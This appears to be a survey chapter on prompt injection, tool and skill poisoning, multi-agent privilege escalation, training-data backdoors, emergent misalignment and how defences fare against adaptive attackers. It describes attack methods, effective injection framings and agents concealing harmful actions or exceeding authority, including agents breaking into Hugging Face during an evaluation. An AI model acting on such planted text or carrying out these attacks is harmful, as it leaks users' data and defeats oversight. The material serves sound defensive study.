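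Their remedy gives Progent only the user's original messages, authenticated on arrival and kept word for word, while the agent reads the summary. With this change, no attack succeeded in 40 replayed test episodes. The remedy doesn't protect a user who tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives. In October 2026 OpenAI changed Guardian, which reviews risky actions in Codex, so that it attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. The confusion can also arise without an attacker. One Codex user reported a summary that presented the assistant's plan as something the user had authorised.

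### Poisoned tools

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in the tool descriptions that an agent reads through MCP. If the manager installs a free currency converter, the attacker might have written in its description that all outgoing email has to pass through a "security" address. The assistant reads this description in every session with the converter connected, so it might send her next email to that address even if she never converts any currency.

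*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) built 1,348 such attacks around 45 real MCP servers and tested them on 20 model settings. It counted an attack as successful only if the model used a different, legitimate tool to do the harm, because a call to a trusted tool is less likely to arouse suspicion. The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid attempts on average, and in 72.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks, so in most failed attacks the model ignored the instruction or called the wrong tool.

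Commands borrowed from ordinary prompt-injection tests almost never worked in a tool description. Successful commands specified when to act, what to do and why it was supposedly necessary, which made them resemble rules for using the tools.

The models in that test are now old, but *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports July 2026 tests of 18 models, including GPT-5.5, in twelve frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. Attacks succeeded in 4.6% of attempts in AG2 and 24.1% in LlamaIndex. Both frameworks ran the same models with the same prompts and tool definitions, so the surrounding software made a large difference. The lower rates don't prove that models have improved since *MCPTox*, because the two studies used different attacks.

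*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested the same attacks on older and newer models, using tools that web pages offer to agents, and found mixed results. For attacks that relied on a misleading description, average success on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the type, generally somewhat below the rates on two older models. Two other attacks exploited weaknesses in the protocol itself and still succeeded in 94% and 100% of attempts. Better judgement in the model helps against a suspicious description, but it may do little when the protocol lets an attacker's tool replace a genuine one.

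### Malicious skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. People share skills through public marketplaces. An installed skill persists by design, since the agent consults it whenever a matching task comes up.

*MalSkills* (2026) reports an audit of about 150,000 skills from seven marketplaces. An automatic detector flagged 620. Two security researchers independently examined each one, a third settled their disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious. That is about 0.27% of the skills audited and probably an underestimate, because nobody checked the skills that the detector did not flag. Three of the marketplaces already advertised security checks, yet they contained 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills. A separate audit, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as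 malicious, or about 0.16%.

The share of malicious skills can be much higher in a single marketplace at a particular time. In early 2026, the security firm Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). A later analysis, described in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to a single account. Publishing a skill required only one file and an account more than a week old. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts. A few prolific publishers can therefore greatly change the overall rate, which helps explain why the audits disagree.

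Much of this is ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced them to a few large campaigns with familiar aims such as stealing passwords, which a program can do when someone installs it, without manipulating a model.

Some skills did target the agent's behaviour. *MalSkillBench* reports two that rewrote the agent's description of its identity and goals. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found some that registered the agent with an attacker's command server and others that planted hidden skills, which would remain if the manager deleted the original.

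### How one ServiceNow agent enlisted another

An attacker can also get one agent to pass a task to another that has more powerful tools. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which secures business software, demonstrated this in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI platform, which customers use to handle support tickets and other internal records.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read and change records. He then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. As this user, he filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy the contents of a different, confidential ticket into this one. He added that the agent could find other agents to help if it couldn't do this itself.

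When an administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, the agent couldn't carry out the planted instruction alone, so ServiceNow's software searched for a suitable agent and passed the work to the second one. The second agent could open the confidential ticket because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who started the interaction, in this case the administrator. It copied the contents into the first ticket, where the low-privileged user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to send records out by email.

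Three default settings made the collaboration possible: the standard models support it, agents published in the same place join the same team, and published agents can be discovered by their teammates. The attack also required tools that could run without a person's approval. AppOmni advises customers to supervise powerful tools and divide agents into smaller teams. It has a commercial interest in the risk because it sells a monitoring product for ServiceNow agents, launched in November 2025. However, ServiceNow did not dispute the demonstration.

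When Costello reported his findings, ServiceNow's security team confirmed that the behaviour was intended. According to his account in AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the team replied that the system was operating "as designed". ServiceNow updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks, but left the feature on by default. Costello agreed that the behaviour wasn't a fault in the AI, and told The Hacker News (2025) that this made the discovery alarming. He thinks customers should have to turn the feature on themselves.

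ServiceNow's answer accurately describes the software, since each agent had permission to do what it did. But the administrator had asked only for a ticket to be categorised, so behavioural integrity failed even though the agents broke no access rule. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with two programs instead of one.

The case also shows why dividing work among agents may not reduce an attacker's options. Splitting the office assistant into six agents cut the routes for stealing data from 60 to two only because the agents couldn't pass text to each other. If any agent can recruit the others, an email to one can lead a second to open a file and a third to send it out, and all 60 routes are available again.

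### Promptware

Some researchers now treat such attacks as a kind of malware. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) defines promptware as text, images or audio that exploit an application's language model to carry out malicious activity. It divides an attack into seven stages, though an attack can skip some, and applies this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

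| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model overrides its safety rules or other limits | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The planted text has the model find out what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the agent new instructions | 2 |
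| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The agent leaks data or does other harm | 36 |

The first and last stages are well established in commercial products, as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak showed. The count for privilege escalation uses a loose definition. It includes EchoLeak because Copilot automatically mixed the attacker's email with internal documents, although this isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense.

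In nine of the 17 cases, the manipulation persisted only because a hostile email or document stayed where the agent might retrieve it again. Six cases show stronger persistence, because the attack changed the agent's own memory or settings. In September 2024, for example, a researcher used a web page to plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which made it leak data from later conversations.

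Command and control through the agent itself has appeared in two products. In October 2024, a demonstration put an entry in ChatGPT's memory that told it to keep checking a GitHub page for new commands. In the other case, Reprompt, the attacker's control lasted for only one session. In several other cases, the attacker used a prompt injection to install conventional malware, which then took over communication with the attacker. A company would need ordinary security software to find that malware, and clearing the agent's memory would not remove it.

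The term "lateral movement" covers quite different events. In one attack, a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to operate the same user's other applications and smart-home devices. The Morris II worm, demonstrated in March 2024, made email assistants copy the attacker's text into outgoing messages so that it could infect the recipients' assistants. In two later demonstrations, the attacks also copied themselves, one through ChatGPT and one through the code repositories that coding assistants use. The evidence for reconnaissance is the weakest, since the only case involved an unnamed application.

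No case went beyond five stages. Brodt and colleagues list 22 cases with at least four stages, although their abstract gives 21. The number of such cases rose from none of 3 in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in the period from 2025 through January 2026. They take this as evidence that attacks are growing more elaborate. But they chose prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to publish attacks more complex than earlier ones. The rise is therefore better evidence of what is now possible than of what criminals do.

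An attack with more stages doesn't necessarily do more damage, either. In November 2024 someone directly messaged an agent called Freysa and persuaded it to transfer $47,000 from the cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. The attack involved no persistence, remote control or spread to other systems.

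## Whether manipulation alters one action, a whole session or the model itself

After an attack, the manager needs to know whether she can keep using the office assistant and what she has to clean or replace first. That depends on whether the attack changed one action, the rest of a session or the model's dispositions (how it tends to respond to any input). Agents can also exceed their authority with no outside attacker, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026, but that is a separate problem.

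### The removal test

All three can be tested in the same way, by removing the attacker's content and seeing whether the agent returns to its earlier behaviour.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) describes an agent as a policy π_θ(o), which gives the probability of each action when the agent observes o, where θ is the model's weights. The observation o can stand for everything the model reads, including saved notes and tool descriptions. A prompt injection changes o but not θ. Because the probabilities depend only on θ and o, they are the same as before the injection if the harness later gives the model exactly what it would have read without the attacker.

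Suppose the dishonest supplier's email makes the assistant send him the customer list once. In a new conversation that doesn't retrieve the email, the assistant behaves as it did before the attack, although the supplier still has the list.

Suppose the email claims the supplier handles the company's invoices, and the assistant spends the afternoon sending him copies. Deleting the email after an hour may not stop this, because the assistant's own plan and messages still mention the arrangement. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes planted text that makes an agent copy it into the context at every step, so it survives after the original has dropped out of the context. The assistant recovers when the harness discards everything written under the email's influence, and the simplest way to do that is to start a new session. If memory poisoning has also left a false note, someone has to delete that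 too.

If the supplier's documents changed θ during training, deleting them afterwards does nothing, because the model no longer needs to read them.

| What the attack changed | Does behaviour return after deleting the attacker's original text? | And after a new session with clean notes, tools and settings? |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Yes, though the damage remains | Yes |
| The rest of a session | Not necessarily | Yes |
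| The model's dispositions | No | No |

An assistant that passes this test is back to how it was before the attack. It still tends to obey such an email, so a second copy of the email would have the same chance of working.

### How far examples in the context can shift behaviour

In the invoice example, the attack affected only invoices. An attack would be more serious if text in the context could change how a model behaves on subjects the attacker never mentioned. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* without changing any weights. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects such as philosophy. In one version, the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, laid out so that the model would write the next answer. In the other, the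 same advice appeared as extracts from documents.

A second model judged fewer than 1% of the answers harmful when the advice came as extracts. The rate was 30 percentage points higher for financial advice and 32 points higher for sports advice when the advice came as earlier answers. The effect remained on the 35 questions furthest from money, physical danger, medicine and crime, where financial advice led to harmful answers 28.6% of the time when given as earlier answers and 1.1% when given as extracts. People who judged a sample without knowing which version they were reading found a similar gap.

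The layout mattered because it prompted the model to continue a pattern. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to keep the style and attitude of the financial extracts, harmful answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same request produced no harmful answers when the extracts were replaced with safe advice of the same length.

The source of the text mattered more for some models than for others. When asked to continue, Gemini followed the harmful pattern about as readily from tool results as from its own supposed history. Grok 4.1 followed it in up to 35% of answers when it came from the assistant's history, but in fewer than 2% when it came from a tool. Because an outsider's text normally reaches an agent through a tool, this difference would protect Grok against much of this manipulation. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect.

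A system message describing the block of text as untrusted evidence also helped. On Gemini, it reduced harmful answers from between 40% and 56% to none out of 105 in each condition, though the researchers did not test optimised attacks against it. They measured answers to questions, not actions with tools, but the results show that text in the context can change how some current models respond on subjects well beyond the text's own, for as long as the text remains there.

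### Whether an injected agent is corrupted

On one view, injection deceives an agent but doesn't change it. An accountant who pays a forged invoice has made a mistake, but the forger hasn't altered her character. Similarly, the supplier's email doesn't change the assistant's weights, and other companies that use the same model see no difference. The same is true of thought injection, because the forged reasoning disappears with the context.

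On the other view, the system includes its memory, tools and settings, so corrupting these corrupts its behaviour. The manager authorised an assistant, and the model's weights are only part of it. Two copies of the same model with different notes about Harlow's bank details will pay different accounts. An agent such as HERMES carries a poisoned note into every session. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classes attacks on memory and on training as poisoning, since both control an agent's later behaviour.

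The first view is right about the repair. A company that finds an injection should look for the fault in what the model read, and doesn't have to retrain or replace the model. But an assistant whose weights are unchanged may still be unsafe to use, because the note that misdirects it may still be in its memory.

Behavioural integrity is a property of the whole agent, not just the model, so the second view fits it better. But it is hard to say which text in the context should count as part of the system. If all of it did, every email would alter the system, and an assistant that had merely read a false claim would count as corrupted.

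An agent can reasonably be called corrupted when the effect of manipulation carries over from one task to the next. An email that causes a single leak therefore breaks behavioural integrity without corrupting the agent. A poisoned note saved for later tasks corrupts the agent but not the model, and poisoned training corrupts the model. Repairs take more work in the same order, from deleting a message to retraining the model.

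### Poisoned training documents

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the public web. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. Anyone who publishes web pages may be able to place text in the pretraining data without access to the developer's systems. Researchers who study attacks of this kind usually try to create a backdoor in the model, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

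*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of how long such backdoors last. It trained backdoors into models and found that they survived later safety training, more often in larger models. But it introduced them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and outsiders usually have no access to that stage.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned training documents an outsider would need to corrupt a model. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained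 the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would have been 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the study's average length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. The attacker's work may therefore stay the same as models and their training sets grow, while the poisoned documents become harder to find.

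Writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Anthropic writes in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

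A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that would matter more to a company using agents. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean post-training data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website when the trigger appeared. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model.

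Some of the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in prose, for example in a note about a software change. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the prose documents led the largest agent to produce the command for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 3.2% for the sample conversations. The user's own request supplied this trigger, so the attacker would not have to plant anything once the agent was in use. When the trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place in text the agent reads, the rate for the prose documents was 10.5%.

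These percentages count a request as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 92.7% rate would mean about 8% per attempt, since 1 − (1 − 0.08)³² is about 93%. If some requests set off the backdoor much more often than others, the average per attempt would be higher. Hu and colleagues argue that this looser count is appropriate because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

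On the same measure, success with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Commercial models are far larger, and nobody has tested whether the trend holds at that size.

This experiment also used far more than 250 poisoned documents, since 0.1% of the training text came to about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests. The two studies used different models and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But making a harmful action survive post-training seems to require much more poison than making a model produce gibberish straight after pretraining.

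Backdoors can also make the removal test misleading. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did ordinary tasks about as well as clean agents. A tester who removed the trigger would see normal behaviour and might conclude nothing was wrong with the model. For a change in the weights, the right comparison is with a model that never trained on the attacker's documents, but a company that buys access to a finished model can't make that comparison.

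### When narrow training has broad effects

A backdoor ties one behaviour to one trigger, but fine-tuning can also change a model far more widely than its examples would suggest. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the original experiment and later work.

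Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested hiring a killer. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

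Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from their content. One proposed explanation is that many kinds of harmful behaviour depend on the same internal features, so training that strengthens a feature for one kind makes the others more likely too. Other researchers have found signs of this, including a feature associated with a "toxic persona", but the cause is not settled.

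Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less often in twelve open models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the flagships of the two largest families, showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. They also point out that the eight questions were chosen for their interesting answers, and that the misalignment rate was 6% on the original study's 48 pre-registered questions.

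The *Nature* paper expressed doubt that stopping the training early would help, based on tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it usually helped. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varying the learning schedule for one narrow task, but found no strong run that kept the model better aligned while fitting the training examples equally well. Both results are possible if avoiding misalignment means giving up a little performance on the task.

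A model can also appear aligned in ordinary tests but misbehave in a setting that resembles its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, harmless answers. These models appeared aligned in standard tests, but when the system prompt mentioned coding, those trained on more insecure code gave more misaligned answers. Early stopping may have a similar weakness. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version, while their early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did as well as a model trained on secure code.

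Emergent misalignment usually starts with a developer's own choice of training data, so it doesn't need an attacker. An attacker would find it difficult to cause, because few outsiders could supply enough of a company's fine-tuning data. One study that Betley and colleagues cite found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that smaller shares can still do harm that standard tests miss. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when a trigger word appeared, which would combine broad misalignment with the concealment of a backdoor.

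### From an injected agent into training data

An attacker may not need to supply training examples if he can get an agent to produce them. To save money on human demonstrations, developers increasingly have a capable "teacher" agent carry out tasks, then fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on the transcripts. Boisvert and colleagues show how a prompt injection can pass from teacher to student. The attacker hides an instruction and a trigger in a web page or tool result. The teacher reads it and leaks a user's data, the transcript records the leak as a normal step, and the student learns to leak data when the trigger appears.

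In one test, 200 of 4,000 training transcripts were poisoned in this way, and in another, 1,242 of about 54,000. Boisvert and colleagues also studied attackers who supplied poisoned transcripts directly or released a model that already had a backdoor. All three methods worked, and a small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential data with over 80% success. The student models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Further training that rewarded completed tasks improved their ordinary work but left the backdoor in place. Screening the transcripts either failed to reduce the attacks or raised too many false alarms to be practical.

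An injection that would have passed the removal test in the teacher therefore fails it in the student. The attacker can remove the instruction once the transcripts have been collected, and only the harmless-looking trigger needs to stay.

There appears to be no documented case of this in a model in public use. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies usually keep their post-training data private and a successful backdoor would be hard to notice. Planted instructions have very probably entered pretraining data, since Khodayari and colleagues found them on thousands of pages in Common Crawl and developers train on text from the public web. But a page with an instruction on it doesn't show an agent obeying, and the student learned to leak data from examples of an agent doing so.

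Developers also deliberately train models on transcripts that contain injections. *RAISED* (2026) inserts injections into the tool results of 10,000 recorded tasks and trains the model to respond as it would have without them. A poisoned transcript thus does harm through the agent's recorded response to the injection, and a developer who can correct that response can use the same text to train the model to resist injections.

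Some agents keep training on their own work for a user, so they have no separate collection stage. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) reports that this training makes personal agents less robust to indirect prompt injection. Each of its training runs updated the model 64 times, using 48 practice items. If the office assistant learned this way, a new session with clean notes might no longer restore it, and the company would have to keep an earlier copy of the weights to return to.

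## How well training and filters resist prompt injection

A company can try to make its office assistant resist planted text without rebuilding it. The model's developer can train the model to give outside text less authority, and the company can mark that text before the model reads it or run a detector for injections. Even together, these defences can only make an attack less likely to work, because the assistant still reads trusted and untrusted text in one context and keeps all its tools. Published estimates of how likely an attack is to work range from nearly zero to nearly 100%, sometimes for the same defence, largely because testers differ in how much effort they put into the attacks.

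### Training a model to rank its sources

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model whose instructions to follow when they conflict. A developer prepares conversations in which a lower-ranking source contradicts a higher-ranking one, then rewards the model for following the higher one. If Harlow's email asks for the customer list but the manager wanted only a summary, the developer rewards a response that summarises the email without acting on its request. Training changes the model's weights, so it adds no extra step when the agent runs.

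The ranking may not carry over to an attack unlike anything in the training data. The model can also learn the ranking well and still mistake one source for another, as in the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues.

Training can also make a model ignore instructions it should follow. If the manager asks the assistant to follow a supplier's setup guide, she wants it to obey the guide's instructions. AgentDyn, a test described in *StepGuard* (2026), helps check for this kind of over-training because its tasks include helpful instructions from third parties. A model that ignored everything in a tool result would be safe from injection but would fail those tasks.

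### Marking outside text

Marking labels the text of a tool result with its source. Spotlighting does this by putting special delimiters around text according to its source, and the prompt tells the model how to treat each part. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads the request last. A company can use either method with a model it rents, since neither needs access to the weights. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting among Microsoft's defences, alongside a detector called Prompt Shields.

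But delimiters, like role labels, work only to the extent that they affect what the model does. Repeating the request helps against text that distracts the model from its task, but much less against text that presents the attacker's action as a step the task requires. If the supplier's email says that nobody can book the meeting until the attendees are registered on his website, reminding the assistant to book the meeting gives it a reason to register them.

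*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on agents that help run computer networks. Three small open-weight models each faced 80 attacks planted in tickets, alerts and logs. Some attacks were obvious and others more plausible, such as a false claim that someone had already approved a change. With no defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the 240 cases. A safety instruction in the prompt reduced this to 25.6%, a repeated reminder to 21.7% and spotlighting to 18.3%. A second model call, which reviewed each proposed action without seeing the planted text, reduced the rate to 10.0%.

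Spotlighting clearly helped these models, but nearly one attack in five still worked. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But the researchers wrote their attacks in advance and didn't revise them when a defence blocked them, so attackers who adapt may succeed more often.

### Detecting injections

A detector is a separate classifier that labels or scores a passage as a possible prompt injection. If it flags the passage, the harness removes the passage or stops the task. Many detectors are small language models fine-tuned on known injections and harmless text. Others judge the agent's actions instead. *StepGuard*, for example, tests a guard model that runs just before each tool call.

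A detector that screens incoming text often doesn't have the user's instructions, so it can't distinguish a routine request from an attack worded the same way. Detectors missed both the EchoLeak email and the forged records in Choi and colleagues' study.

A company can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 passages a day, one of which is an injection. If the detector catches 90% of injections and flags 2% of harmless passages, it raises about 20 false alarms for each attack it catches. If each alarm stops a task, the manager will soon want to switch the detector off.

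Some detectors test whether outside text can control a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel gives a separate model the suspect passage and a secret key, with instructions to repeat the key and ignore the passage. If the model fails to repeat the key, the passage has probably taken control of it. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call without the user's original request, the outside text probably caused it. Both methods fail if an attacker can write text that appears harmless during the check.

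### AgentDojo and fixed attacks

Researchers usually test these defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its agents have tools that read and change data in these settings, and the attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email.

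The original version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security tests: 40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran 13 models from six providers on it.

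Ordinary code determines the result by checking the simulated data afterwards, for example to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that manipulated the agent might also manipulate the judge. They report how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. A defence has to do well on all three measures, since an agent that refuses to act would resist attacks but complete no tasks.

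Debenedetti and colleagues first tested models that are now old, but their results show how much a score depends on the particular attack. A generic planted message succeeded in 45.8% of tests on GPT-4o. When the message addressed the model by the wrong name, the rate fell to 23.7%. Choosing the best of four wordings for each test raised success by about another 10%. Adding a detector cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but it flagged so much harmless text that the agent finished noticeably fewer tasks. Repeating the user's request also worked fairly well, though the researchers doubted that it would stop an injection written with that defence in mind.

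*AgentDojo* lets researchers add new attacks, and warned against treating it as a fixed test. Many later papers nevertheless reported a defence's score against existing attacks. Such a score can mislead because the defence's designers may have trained it on the same attacks or similar ones. A real attacker can also change the parts of an attack that the defence recognises, and will keep only the versions that work.

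### What happens when the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, choosing a method for each. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. One method is a search in which a language model proposes variations on an attack, a program scores how close each comes to succeeding, and the best variations start the next round. Another method also trains the attacking model on these scores. The researchers checked every success by hand.

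Three of the defences, RPO, Circuit Breakers and in part Model Armor, aim at jailbreaks. The rest mainly concern prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | – | 98% |
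| Circuit Breakers | Trains against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | – | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains against injections | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect hostile text | – | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret key | Near zero missed | Every case tested |
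| MELON | Runs the agent twice | – | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The successful attacks exploited the weaknesses of each design. Against the trained models, most attempts imitated instructions from the system's developer. Many of the texts that passed the detectors looked like company procedure and contained nothing openly hostile. Against MELON, the attacking model found text that triggered the harmful action only in the real run, sometimes before anyone had told it how MELON worked.

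The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. On a subset where the human attacks and the automated search could be compared, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, and at least one person succeeded in every case.

These rates are for a determined attacker with ample resources. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and their attack on the detectors received the detector's score after every attempt. The dishonest supplier can't see how the manager's detector scored his email. But if her company uses a product he can buy, he can test messages on his own copy until one gets through. The rates also can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the tests and attack methods differed.

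A detector that fails against such an attacker may still stop copied attacks, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for that limited purpose. Most of the injections that Google and Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web were copied and unsophisticated. A 1% attack success rate on a fixed test does not measure the chance that a motivated competitor gets the customer list.

### The Gray Swan competition

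*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public test of whole agents run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The test was a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool, sponsored by AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%.

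The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in eight. Each scenario specified the user's request, where the attacker could write, and the harmful action the attacker had to make the agent take. In one, the agent was checking for urgent email, and the attacker had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. The harmful actions resembled the agent's real work, which made them harder to recognise than an unrelated command.

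The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants so they couldn't pick a model by reputation.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, at 0.5%. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Tool-using agents were the easiest to attack (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). More capable models were slightly more resistant, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. A model's family and training seemed to matter more than its capability.

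These rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions because the competition counts an attack as successful only if the assistant also conceals what it did. If the assistant sends the customer list to a competitor and then tells the manager, the attack counts as a failure, even though the company has lost the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough to count as a success in roughly half of those. The most resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

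### Which attacks worked, and where else they worked

Fake reasoning, or thought injection, was the most successful of 27 strategies, working in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the model to skip its safety checks worked in 4.1%, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked in 4.0%. The exact order means little, because language models sorted the attempts into strategies and a single participant could submit many similar attempts. Still, thought injection ranked near the top for the OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight models alike.

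One attack template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. A single participant contributed all 63 successful attacks based on this template.

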